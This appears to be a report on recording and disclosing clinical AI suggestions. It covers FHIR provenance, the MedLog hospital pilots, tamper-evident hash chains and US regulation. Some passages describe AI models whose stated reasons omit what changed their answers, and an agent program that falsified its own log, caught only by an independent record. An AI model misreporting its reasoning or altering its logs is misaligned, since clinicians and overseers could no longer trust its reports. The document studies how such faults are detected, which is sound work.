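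FHIR has no separate resource for AI models, so HL7 uses Device, which covers software as well as physical equipment and has fields for the manufacturer, name, version and model card. HL7 suggests that a hospital represent each new configuration, including a change of prompt, as a Device and refer to it in later Provenance resources. The hospital can then distinguish between configurations of an assistant whose instructions change while its name stays the same, provided that the vendor reports each change.

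The prompt goes in its own document, which the Provenance resource points to. It may include the vendor's standing instructions and the doctor's question. Storing the prompt as a shared document, instead of copying it into each Provenance resource, makes it easier to find other outputs that used the same prompt. Prompts often contain patient data, so they need the same protection as the chart.

In the November build, the label is mandatory but Provenance is optional. A hospital could follow the guide completely and still have thousands of labelled suggestions with no record of which model produced them. HL7 acknowledges that anyone who wants to trace a faulty model must require Provenance in their own policy.

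### Provenance and AuditEvent

HL7 illustrates the difference between Provenance and the audit trail with an appointment in which an AI system searches a patient's whole medical history and then helps the doctor write a report. An AuditEvent can record that search, along with any records the AI tried to open but wasn't allowed to see. Provenance lists only the information the AI determined was relevant and used in its analysis.

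Refused requests for records can matter for a diagnosis. If the breathless patient's surgical letter was in a restricted part of the chart, an AuditEvent could show that the assistant requested it and was denied access. Provenance would omit the letter, so a reviewer might conclude that the assistant had overlooked it.

HL7's example relies too much on the AI's own account of what it used. Language models often omit hints that changed their answers from their stated reasoning, so a model's list of its sources may have the same gaps. A safer rule is to list everything the software put in the prompt, since the software can record this exactly. If the hospital also wants the model's own list, it can store that separately and label it as the model's account.

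The guide doesn't define what an AuditEvent for an AI run should contain. HL7 Austria's *EUAITransparencyIG* (2026), an early draft, would require exact start and end times, the input data and a digital signature. FHIR allows only one initiator per AuditEvent and advises leaving that field empty if the initiator is unclear. This is sensible because a wrong name could mislead an investigator more than a blank would.

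### A completed record

The table below shows a MedLog record for the invented case and where each fact would go in FHIR. "Log only" means the hospital keeps the fact out of the chart.

| Field | Entry | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event E1, run R1, no parent; inputs fetched and model called on 3 March at 14:05 | Time in Provenance; identifiers in the log only |
| Model | Assistant 4.2, instruction set 17, guideline library of 1 February; link to model card | Device, which Provenance lists as an agent |
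| User | Called by the health-record software when Dr A opened the chart; Dr A asked no question | AuditEvent |
| Target | The patient, emergency visit of 3 March | Patient link in the suggestion itself |
| Inputs | Heart rate 108; blood oxygen 91%; D-dimer 2,400, stored at 13:50; knee operation on 10 February; full prompt | Provenance, with links to the chart entries and the stored prompt |
| Artifacts | Two passages from the current guideline on pulmonary embolism; raw list with pulmonary embolism at 41% and pneumonia at 39% | Passages in Provenance; raw list in the log only |
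| Outputs | "Possible pulmonary embolism. Consider CT angiogram." No alternative shown | The suggestion, labelled AIAST |
| Outcomes | CT angiogram ordered at 14:09; no clot found; link to the suggestion confirmed by Dr A's click | The order and the scan report |
| Feedback | "Accepted"; no comment | Log only |

With this record, the colleague could answer most of the question in a few minutes. The assistant made the suggestion unprompted, based on a current guideline and four findings that pointed towards a clot. The colleague would also learn that the model rated pneumonia almost as likely and that the screen left it out, neither of which appears in the chart line "AI suggestion accepted". The hospital could fix this display fault without changing the model.

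The hospital can't tell from the record which of the four findings mattered most, but it can use the record to rerun the same version of the AI with the knee operation left out of the input.

Hospital logs don't cover advice that patients bring from their own AI tools. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, propose that clinicians establish which platform produced the advice, what data it used, what period those data cover and how uncertain the advice is. Nobody has yet validated their framework, and they recognize that it could add to clinicians' paperwork. If an app has convinced a patient that she has a clot, one line in the note might be enough, giving the app's name, the date and whether the app had access to her test results.

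### What to keep when an agent takes several steps

An agent can reach a correct diagnosis through unsound steps, so it is worth storing every step and not only the final recommendation, even though this takes more storage.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the US hospital records database MIMIC-IV, and 108 written cases from the public benchmark ASCENT. The researchers replayed each case in stages, 1,298 in all. At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence that clinicians could have had by then and had to recommend tests, treatments and whether to admit, move or discharge the patient. Seven systems worked on the Chinese cases, and four of them also worked on the rest.

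A language model rated every decision, and clinicians then rated a sample to correct its figures. For each of 300 complete sequences in the sample, three people with clinical backgrounds independently scored the potential harm of every decision from 0 to 3. Senior physicians settled the large disagreements. Decisions scoring 2 or more, meaning moderate or severe harm, were classed as potentially unsafe.

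| Cases | Correct diagnoses reached through a potentially unsafe decision | 95% interval | Correct diagnoses reached through a clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but in 35.2% of those it made at least one potentially unsafe decision before reaching the diagnosis. It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially unsafe decision in only about 59% of the Chinese cases.

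These percentages measure potential harm rather than actual injury, since nobody acted on the recommendations and a doctor would have overruled some of them. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as harmful. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot study, their agreement on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters saw none of the later evidence, but they knew each patient's final diagnosis, which may have made missed opportunities look more obvious.

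Most of the seven systems were also single models that made a new decision at each stage of a hospital stay, and only two were teams of agents. The study is therefore indirect evidence about an agent that takes twelve steps within one minute. But such an agent can also take a bad early step that goes unnoticed because its final answer is correct.

The hospital has to decide what to store before it knows how the case ends. If the hospital saved space by keeping detailed records only of cases in which the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, it would delete the detailed records of every case in the table above.

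Omissions also need a record. In the Chinese cases, the failure physicians identified most often was leaving out a time-critical action, at 42.0%, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early. A log of recommendations contains nothing about a drug the agent never recommended. Suppose another patient, who does have a clot, waits six hours because an agent first suggests repeating a blood test. The agent then recommends the scan and gets the diagnosis right. To recognize the delay, a reviewer needs the time of the first step, the evidence the agent had then, and its complete answer, even if that answer was to do nothing yet.

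The third item to record is the exact text of any correction. The team took 150 cases in which a system had made an error and reran the next two stages from that point with different feedback. Only telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while explaining what was wrong, what to do instead and why resolved 73.6%. The explanation worked about equally well in prose and in a structured format.

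A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed the fuller correction within two stages in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after the bare instruction. The corrections themselves rarely introduced a risk. More likely, the systems kept applying a correction after the patient's condition had changed. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a full correction and 13% after a bare one. If the log contained only the word "corrected", nobody could trace such a problem back to advice that was right when it was given.

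For each step an agent takes, the hospital should keep the run and parent identifiers, the time, the model version, links to the inputs, each tool's response, the decision and any correction. Full reasoning text takes more space and is less reliable as an explanation. Noori and colleagues would let hospitals store it continuously, for a random sample, or when something such as a high-risk case or a major update calls for closer attention. Hospitals should select some cases at random because an agent can reach a correct diagnosis through unsafe steps.

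Most of this belongs in the log, not the chart. In HL7's appointment example, only the finished report enters the patient's record, not the AI's temporary analysis. Leaving the analysis out is reasonable because a later reader might mistake a discarded possibility for a diagnosis. But if the log doesn't keep it either, nobody can review the steps that led to the report. In its July build, HL7 described agent workflows as complex to capture and suggested attaching a process diagram, with an example still to come.

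### A minimum set

For places with little infrastructure, Noori and colleagues describe a minimal version of MedLog with only the header, the model and the outputs. That is a good start, but it leaves out the patient. A small hospital could instead rank facts by two tests: how much other information each one unlocks, and whether anyone could recover it later from somewhere else. That gives the following order:

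1. **The time, an event identifier and the patient.** These connect the suggestion to everything the hospital already stores, including the chart, the orders and the audit log. If they are missing, the other fields describe a suggestion that nobody can place.
2. **The model version, including its instructions, thresholds and guideline library.** The chart doesn't contain this information, and a vendor's list of release dates isn't enough when two doctors may have different versions on the same day.
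3. **The output as the doctor saw it.** A language model may give a different answer when someone reruns it, so a lost answer may be lost for good.
4. **The inputs, as links to chart entries with the time the system stored each one.** This ranks below the output only because many health-record systems keep old values. If the hospital's system overwrites them, it needs to store the values themselves, and this item should move up to second place.
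5. **The caller, with the run and parent identifiers.** These take up almost no space. For a single call, an investigator can often work out the caller from the time and the patient.
6. **The clinician's response, with a reason if the clinician rejects the suggestion.** The order for a scan will be in the chart anyway, but a suggestion that the doctor rejected may leave no other trace.

The list omits later outcomes because scan results and final diagnoses are already in the chart and can be found using the first item. It also omits reasoning text because it is long and unreliable.

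Which items to record first depends on the software. A hospital can recalculate a simple risk score from the model version and the inputs, so the inputs matter more than the output. For an agent, the run and parent identifiers should come second, because without them the hospital can't tell which model calls led to the suggestion. The AIAST label takes one code per resource, so even a hospital that can record only the first item should add the label to whatever the assistant writes in the chart.

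## What logging has found in hospitals, and how to keep a sound log

Noori and colleagues proposed MedLog in October 2025 and have since used it to log four working AI systems in three countries.

| Place | What the AI system does | Duration | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns of worsening tetanus, using a wearable sensor | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
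| San Diego | Answers questions about patients' charts for sepsis quality reports | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

### Bern

The University Hospital of Bern uses a system called BEACON, which estimates every five minutes whether an intensive care patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. After it went live, doctors reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who remained stable, so an early alarm did little to identify who was in danger. The hospital stopped sending doctors alarms from the first hour. Noori and colleagues don't report how this change affected patients.

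The log also showed that BEACON underestimated risk when a patient's latest lactate result was old, a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is one of BEACON's most important inputs. The researchers grouped records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure by the age of the latest lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, although these patients were also about to deteriorate.

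This is probably because doctors order a lactate test when they are worried. In the training data, a recent test often meant trouble and an old one meant staff were not concerned, so the model learned to use the test's age as a clue. A doctor who sees the risk score fall overnight may be reassured even though only the age of the data has changed.

The fall from 0.18 to 0.01 may overstate the fault, because the two averages come from different patients and times. Patients who went a day without a test probably looked healthier, so their lower scores may have been partly justified. The hospital could settle this by rerunning BEACON on logged inputs and changing only the age of the lactate result.

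Earlier tests for this problem had missed it. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, developed the original circulatory model using data from the same hospital. According to Noori and colleagues, Hyland's team checked what would happen if staff measured every patient at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But they had labelled moments with too little blood pressure or lactate data "ambiguous" and left them out of both training and testing. Their definition of circulatory failure includes a high lactate level, so they couldn't mark a prediction right or wrong without a lactate result. Leaving out these moments also removed the times when laboratory data were stale, when BEACON still has to produce a score in live use.

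The researchers could find the fault only because Bern's log recorded the time since the last measurement for every laboratory input. A log of lactate values and risk scores alone would have looked normal.

BEACON may also affect the tests it depends on. Patients had a lactate test within four hours of an alarm 74% of the time, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. Doctors may have ordered the extra tests because of the alarm, or because they noticed the same deterioration that triggered it. If the alarms did prompt the tests, the new results could have kept the next scores high.

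### San Diego, Ho Chi Minh City and New York

In San Diego, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, helps complete an official report on sepsis care. Staff traditionally work through the report's 63 steps by reading charts. The software gets seven answers to each question and uses the majority answer. Noori and colleagues used the log to calculate how often two answers to the same question matched. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so if one answer differs from the other six, 15 pairs match and the agreement is 71%.

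| Question | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the patient pregnant? | 100% |
| Did the patient refuse treatment? | 98.9% |
| Where did the patient go after discharge? | 98.9% |
| Is the patient in a clinical trial? | 98.8% |
| Had the patient already been discharged when the note was written? | 90.0% |
| Did the patient have severe sepsis? | 88.4% |
| Did the patient have an infection? | 86.4% |

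Agreement averaged 95.4% across the 17 questions. It was highest when the chart stated the answer and lowest when the model had to interpret free-text notes, as it would when suggesting a diagnosis. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, since seven identical wrong answers would score 100%. But disagreement is a useful warning because a hospital can detect it without knowing the right answer.

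The tetanus model in Ho Chi Minh City raised more alerts as patients got worse, but it kept raising them while patients recovered. The researchers could suggest a reason because they knew where the training data came from. More than 70% of the training patients came from studies that stopped recording around the fifth day in hospital, when tetanus is usually at its worst, so the model was trained on little data from recovery.

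In New York, the fault was confined to evening appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of them, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so overall accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. They also had a different mix of clinics, with women's health accounting for 42.2% of them but only 5.9% of appointments at other times.

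Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) describes the protocol as "validated across four real-world pilots". The pilots are good evidence that hospitals can keep such logs and use them to find faults, but they don't show that logging improves patients' health, because none compared outcomes with and without it. Bern's log was part of a randomized trial, but the trial compares intensive care units with and without BEACON's alerts. BiotechHunter's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON* lists 1,962 planned participants for the trial and a primary completion date of May 2027.

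Only the Bern and Ho Chi Minh City systems predict a patient's condition during care. San Diego's prepares quality reports and New York's helps with scheduling. Unlike the assistant in the pulmonary embolism case, none of the four suggests diagnoses to a doctor.

### What a log costs to store

Bern's 223,840 records over 114 days average about 1,960 a day. One record every five minutes is 288 a day per patient, so the records cover about seven patients at a time.

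The storage a log needs depends on what each record contains. A short record might take 2 kilobytes, enough for the identifiers, times, model version, score and pointers to the chart entries the model used. A full trace of prompts, retrieved passages and reasoning might take 200 kilobytes, or roughly 33,000 words.

| Type of record | Assumed size | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record | 2 kB | 3.9 MB | 1.4 GB |
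| Full trace | 200 kB | 392 MB | 143 GB |

A year of full traces at this rate would fit on an ordinary laptop. A whole hospital needs far more storage, because it may run dozens of models and an agent may make a dozen calls for one suggestion. A hundred systems as busy as Bern's would produce 39 GB of full traces a day. Noori and colleagues expect a hospital's log to grow by gigabytes to terabytes a day. Encryption, backups and search indexes add to the cost of keeping the log.

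Bern kept its records small by storing pointers to the hospital's database instead of copies of the data. This works only if the database keeps old values.

### What hospitals lose by keeping less

A hospital can save space by keeping a random sample of its full traces. If it keeps 5% and a faulty instruction affects ten calls before anyone corrects it, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the sample includes none of the ten. In New York, a 1% sample would have included about 21 of the 2,122 evening records. The missed-appointment rate would then have had a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the 27-point gap found in the full log.

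Another option is risk-triggered capture, which keeps a record only when something looks serious, such as a high risk score. This saves the cases that people are most likely to ask about but loses those in which the model wrongly predicted a low risk. In Bern, a rule that kept only high scores would have discarded the records with a predicted risk of 0.01, which revealed the worst fault. The Ho Chi Minh City system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so its log can't show how often the model missed a patient who was getting worse.

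Tiered retention keeps full traces for a limited time and short records for longer. With a 90-day limit, the colleague who asks about the pulmonary embolism suggestion after three weeks would still find the full trace. But Practice Fusion's opioid alert ran for nearly three years, and by the end a hospital with the same limit would have had only short records for most of that period.

Short records take up so little space that it makes sense to keep one for every call, but only some of the traces. The short records are enough to find every patient who received output from a faulty version. A hospital could select traces by combining sampling with risk-triggered capture and, as Noori and colleagues suggest, keep all of them from pilot studies. It would also have to keep traces for any minimum period required by law.

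### Detecting altered records

A log is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses the same kind of hash that can identify versions of a model. The usual hash function is SHA-256, whose hashes are 64 characters long. The software computes the hash of each record from its contents and the hash of the record before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

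Here *r*ₙ is the content of record *n*, *h*ₙ is its hash, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses the word "GENESIS".

Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100, and the log contains three risk scores, 27, 41 and 18. After a complaint, somebody changes the second score to 14 to make it look as if the model had predicted a low risk.

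| Record | Original score | Stored hash | Score after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 100 × 31 + 27 = 3,127 → **127** | 27 | **127** |
| 2 | 41 | 127 × 31 + 41 = 3,978 → **978** | 14 | 127 × 31 + 14 = 3,951 → **951** |
| 3 | 18 | 978 × 31 + 18 = 30,336 → **336** | 18 | 951 × 31 + 18 = 29,499 → **499** |

To check the log, a program recomputes each hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch, at record 2. Someone could easily find another false record that gives 978 with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

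Someone who controls the whole log can still replace 978 with 951 and 336 with 499, and the false chain will pass the check. The hospital can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside organization. If that organization received 336 before the edit, a chain ending in 499 must be false. Records added since the last hash was sent can still be changed without detection, so a hospital that sends one every hour leaves up to an hour's records unprotected.

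*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposed system for supervising clinical AI agents, requires an outside witness of this kind, storage that can't be overwritten, and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. Its software checked a chain of 100,000 entries, about 51 days of records at Bern's rate, in 656 milliseconds. Speed is therefore no obstacle, although the test ran on a single workstation rather than in live care.

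### Finding calls that nobody logged

A hash chain protects only the records in it. If the software never logs a call, the chain has no gap and every hash is correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to demonstrate the problem. In 28 runs, they made the program that operates an agent falsify its own log, omitting a model reply in half the runs and inventing a sentence in the other half. The log's hash chain passed the check every time because the program had computed the hashes from the false log. Comparing the log with a second one kept outside the program exposed all 28 falsifications.

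Omissions can also be unintentional. One widely used program, run exactly as released, left some of the model's requests out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. Careful reading is a poor safeguard against such errors. In a separate test, panels of three people identified only 37% of the logs that the researchers had altered.

A hospital can look for missing calls by comparing its log with counts kept by other systems. Many hospitals could route requests to AI models through a gateway, a server that passes each request on and counts it. The model host, the company or department that runs the model, has its own count. The patient record contains the suggestions that reached the chart, which a program can find if they have the AIAST label. The figures for one day might be:

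| Source | Who keeps it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| MedLog records | The assistant's software | 497 calls |
| Gateway | The hospital's network team | 500 calls |
| Model host | The vendor | 512 calls |
| Patient record | The health-record system | 480 suggestions, 2 of them without a MedLog record |

Three calls passed through the gateway without a MedLog record. The patient record shows who two of the affected patients were, because it contains suggestions missing from the log. Another 12 calls reached the model without passing through the gateway, perhaps because a clinic had connected its own program directly to the vendor. The patient record has the lowest count, but that alone is no cause for concern, since many calls produce nothing that belongs in a chart.

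Totals can match by accident if the software drops one call and logs another twice. The comparison is more reliable if all the systems store the same identifier for each call, so that the hospital can look for calls that appear in the gateway's records but not in the log, or the reverse.

The second count is useful only if the team responsible for the first can't change it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) offers a proof that an organization's own records, however well signed, can't establish that it logged everything, because the signed records are the same whether an event was omitted or never happened. A single unlogged call disproves the claim that every call is in the log, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that no call could have bypassed.

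The model host's records are a good independent check because the hospital can't edit them. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. None of these counts include chatbots on doctors' own phones.

### Objections to logging

A log of prompts and answers is a second store of sensitive patient data, and so another target for theft and misuse. On the related issue of recorded consultations, *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box* (Lewis, 2026) argues that health care needs rules to protect patients' privacy and their control over the recordings. A hospital can reduce the risk from a log by storing pointers to patient data instead of copies, using pseudonyms, and protecting the log with the chart's existing access controls.

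Software can delete old data without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the chain covers a hash of each record's sensitive content, not the content itself, so the software can erase the content after a set period and still verify the chain. Someone could work out a short value, such as one test result, by hashing every possibility and comparing the results. To prevent this, the software should add a random number to each value before hashing it, and later erase that number too.

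Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping AI output in the chart and only pointers in the log, so that the log stays outside the legal medical record. This could limit exposure but also make the log harder for patients to obtain. Their other proposal, to include AI records in the health data that patients can download, would be fairer to a patient who wants to know why she had a scan.

Clinicians have reason to worry that managers will use logs to monitor them. The Ho Chi Minh City log classed each alert as "handled" or "ignored", and alerts for the sickest patients were more likely to be ignored. A manager might see that as negligence, although the researchers suggest that the alerts may have been redundant because the deterioration was already obvious. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians strong representation on the bodies that govern the log. Because promises of good governance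 are easy to break, a hospital could also replace clinicians' names with codes and let only its patient-safety committee match codes to names.

Hospitals may fear that logs will be used against them in court, and some lawyers advise against keeping too much AI material. Balonis (2026), however, argues in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* that the American Medical Association's framework for AI shifts liability to health systems, making logs of who accessed which data essential to their defence. He is the security chief of Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

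A log can help or harm either side in a dispute. In the pulmonary embolism case, it would help a doctor accused of overlooking pneumonia, because it would show that the screen had left pneumonia out, but it would harm whoever designed the screen. A hospital without a log is still at risk, since the vendor may have kept its own. Deleting records on a fixed schedule is easier to defend than deleting them after a complaint.

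The most practical objection to logging is that nobody will read the records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used for 14,910 conversations in five months, or about 100 a day. Reading each one for five minutes would take more than eight hours a day. Staff also gave less feedback after the assistant moved from a pilot to routine use, so the hospital can't rely on them to report the assistant's faults.

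Software can check for patterns, so that people need to read only the records behind a warning. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organization, monitors the inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023, the monitoring system flagged a shift in the results of one blood test, and staff traced it to a new testing kit introduced that March. Automatic warnings can be false. In Bern, a monitored difference in accuracy between men and women briefly crossed its threshold in February 2026, probably because each period included few patients.

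Someone still has to decide which warnings matter. Bern's inquiry into early alarms began with complaints from doctors, and the log helped because researchers were available to search it. A hospital without such researchers should at least name one person to receive the warnings and authorize them to change or suspend an alert.

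## What the law requires to be recorded and disclosed

MedLog is voluntary, and a hospital can run an AI assistant without keeping any records of that kind. In the pulmonary embolism case, US rules require the hospital to keep the doctor's order and the scan report, and to track activity in the systems that hold the chart. But as of early December 2026, no general rule in force in the United States or the European Union requires anyone to keep a record of the model call that produced the suggestion. The EU has passed such a rule, but it won't apply to most medical software until August 2028.

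### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and a vendor usually needs its permission before selling one that affects diagnosis. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support. To stay outside device regulation, software has to meet four criteria:

- **Inputs:** it does not analyze medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
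- **Medical information:** it works with facts about a patient, such as a test result, or with published material, such as a guideline.
- **Support:** it gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- **Independent review:** the vendor intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows vendors which products the agency intends to pursue.

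The assistant in the case meets the first two criteria as long as it reads only single results. A D-dimer value in the chart is medical information, and so is one heart-rate reading taken on arrival. The FDA considers hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings a pattern, and software that analyzes them to detect that a patient is getting worse is a device. A hospital could therefore change the assistant's legal status by connecting it to the bedside monitors, even if the model stayed the same.

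The support criterion is harder to meet. The FDA considers software to support a doctor when it offers information and options, but not when it gives a specific diagnosis or instruction. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show only one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

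In the case, the screen showed only pulmonary embolism, which the model scored at 41%, and left out pneumonia, which it scored at 39%. At 39%, pneumonia was not highly improbable, so the vendor could not count on the FDA's leniency. An inspector would need the raw list to see this, because the screen would look the same if pneumonia had scored 1%.

Urgency probably determines the assistant's status. The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. In the agency's examples, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can stay outside device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device, as is an alert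 for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency as part of the support criterion, and the revised guidance moved it to the review criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the move leaves the overall approach the same, and the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The 6 January version also left a reference to urgency under the support criterion, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The FDA deleted wording of this kind from two pages when it reissued the guidance on 29 January.

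The assistant is almost certainly a device, because it raised the possibility of a clot in the lung unprompted in an emergency department, and such a clot can kill within hours. If so, its vendor has to follow the FDA's quality rules, which require it to keep design and release records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after release. Those records can identify version 4.2 and what changed in it, but they don't include each suggestion it made.

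### What the doctor must be able to review

For software that isn't urgent, the review criterion works as a bargain: a vendor that shows enough of the basis for its recommendations can avoid device regulation. The FDA recommends showing:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be;
- a plain-language account of how the vendor developed and tested it, including the data it rests on and the results of any clinical studies;
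- facts about the particular patient, including any input that was missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The sources have to be available and identifiable, for example, a guideline with its date or version. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts that matter most to the decision first. Vendors may use another approach if it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation.

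Two of the FDA's examples show that whether a tool is regulated as a device can depend on provenance. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. Nothing in the examples suggests that the depression tool's rankings are less accurate. The cancer tool, which identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and points out which ones best match the patient, stays outside device regulation. The depression tool is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

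The guidance does not exclude a language model with citations from meeting the criterion. It mentions AI techniques as one possible basis for recommendations, although Covington describes it as silent on AI, and it applies the same standard however complex or secret the software is. A retrieval system can supply several of the items. It can list the chart entries in the prompt, link each claim to a dated guideline passage, and report that a kidney test is missing. The vendor can test the whole system on patients and publish the results.

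Other items are much harder to provide. A vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to describe the data behind it. The FDA classes a mammography tool as a device partly because the tool does not tell the doctor which key variables influenced its recommendations. A language model can list such variables, but its stated reasons often omit what changed the answer. Its citations also don't prove that the answer came from the cited passages. If the model filled a gap from its weights, the doctor is reviewing passages that the recommendation wasn't based on.

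The best candidate for the exemption would be a narrow tool for decisions that can wait. For example, a clinic might use a model to match patients with stable kidney disease to passages in a current guideline, quote each passage and show which of the patient's results meet its conditions. The doctor could then check the match without knowing how the model found it. An assistant that can name any diagnosis for a breathless patient, with a few links underneath, would have a weak case for exemption.

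A vendor can fully meet the criterion just by displaying information that lets the doctor review a recommendation at the time of the decision. The guidance doesn't call for anyone to keep a record of what the doctor saw, so three weeks later the colleague may find no trace of the inputs, passages and warnings that kept the software outside device regulation.

### Source attributes: from HTI-1 to HTI-5

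The certification rules for electronic health records offered another route to disclosure. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, so vendors have a strong reason to comply. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which was called ASTP for a time, oversees the rules.

The HTI-1 rule, which ONC (2024) published in January of that year, required vendors to disclose facts about their decision-support tools called source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several that an investigator would want:

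- who developed the tool and who funded it;
- its release date and any revision dates;
- its output, its intended use and the uses for which it is unsuitable;
- descriptions of the training and test data;
- whether it uses particular demographic or social information about the patient.

Users had to be able to read these attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link. From January 2025, 31 attributes applied to predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Vendors also had to assess and manage the risks of such tools.

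The rule covered only predictive tools that came as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so it did not apply to a chatbot on a doctor's phone. Source attributes also describe a product rather than an individual recommendation. The reviewer could use them to learn which patients' data had trained a risk model and when the vendor last revised it, but not to establish that this patient's score came from that revision.

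Disclosure rules also depend on someone checking what is disclosed. Well before HTI-1, the rules for older kinds of decision support required disclosure of the developer and funding source. Those rules were in force when Practice Fusion ran its opioid alert, but the doctors who saw the alert didn't learn that a drug company had paid for it.

ONC finalized a rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 that removes the 31 attributes and the risk-management duty from certification. The rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027.

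ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, lists the general aims of the change as reducing the burden on developers, making it easier for new companies to enter the market, and focusing certification on exchanging data through FHIR. Developers would have more time for requests from doctors and hospitals. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC's proposal gave two reasons specific to the attributes, their lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

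ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria but removed only 14 in the final rule, a retreat that *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes as significant. The final rule still removes the AI attributes. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports expected savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole rule, so it can't be used to judge what the attributes cost.

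The main objection is that little else in federal law served the same purpose. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow but among the only federal safeguards for transparency in health AI. Nonalgorithmic asks who is exposed once the label is gone. If a recommendation can't be traced, the hospital is an obvious answer, because it has to explain the recommendation to the patient but may no longer have a right to the facts behind it.

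ONC's point about clinical utility is plausible for bedside care, since a doctor with a breathless patient will not read 31 attributes. But a hospital choosing between two products might read them, and so might an investigator who suspects that a model was trained on the wrong patients. Evidence that doctors ignore the label would not show whether these other readers need it. The rule had also been in force for less than two years, which is little time to demonstrate a benefit.

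The FDA's guidance partly overlaps with HTI-1, since a vendor that wants to meet the review criterion has to describe its data and testing. Some vendors therefore have a reason to keep publishing what HTI-1 required. Hospitals can also demand the attributes in their contracts. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

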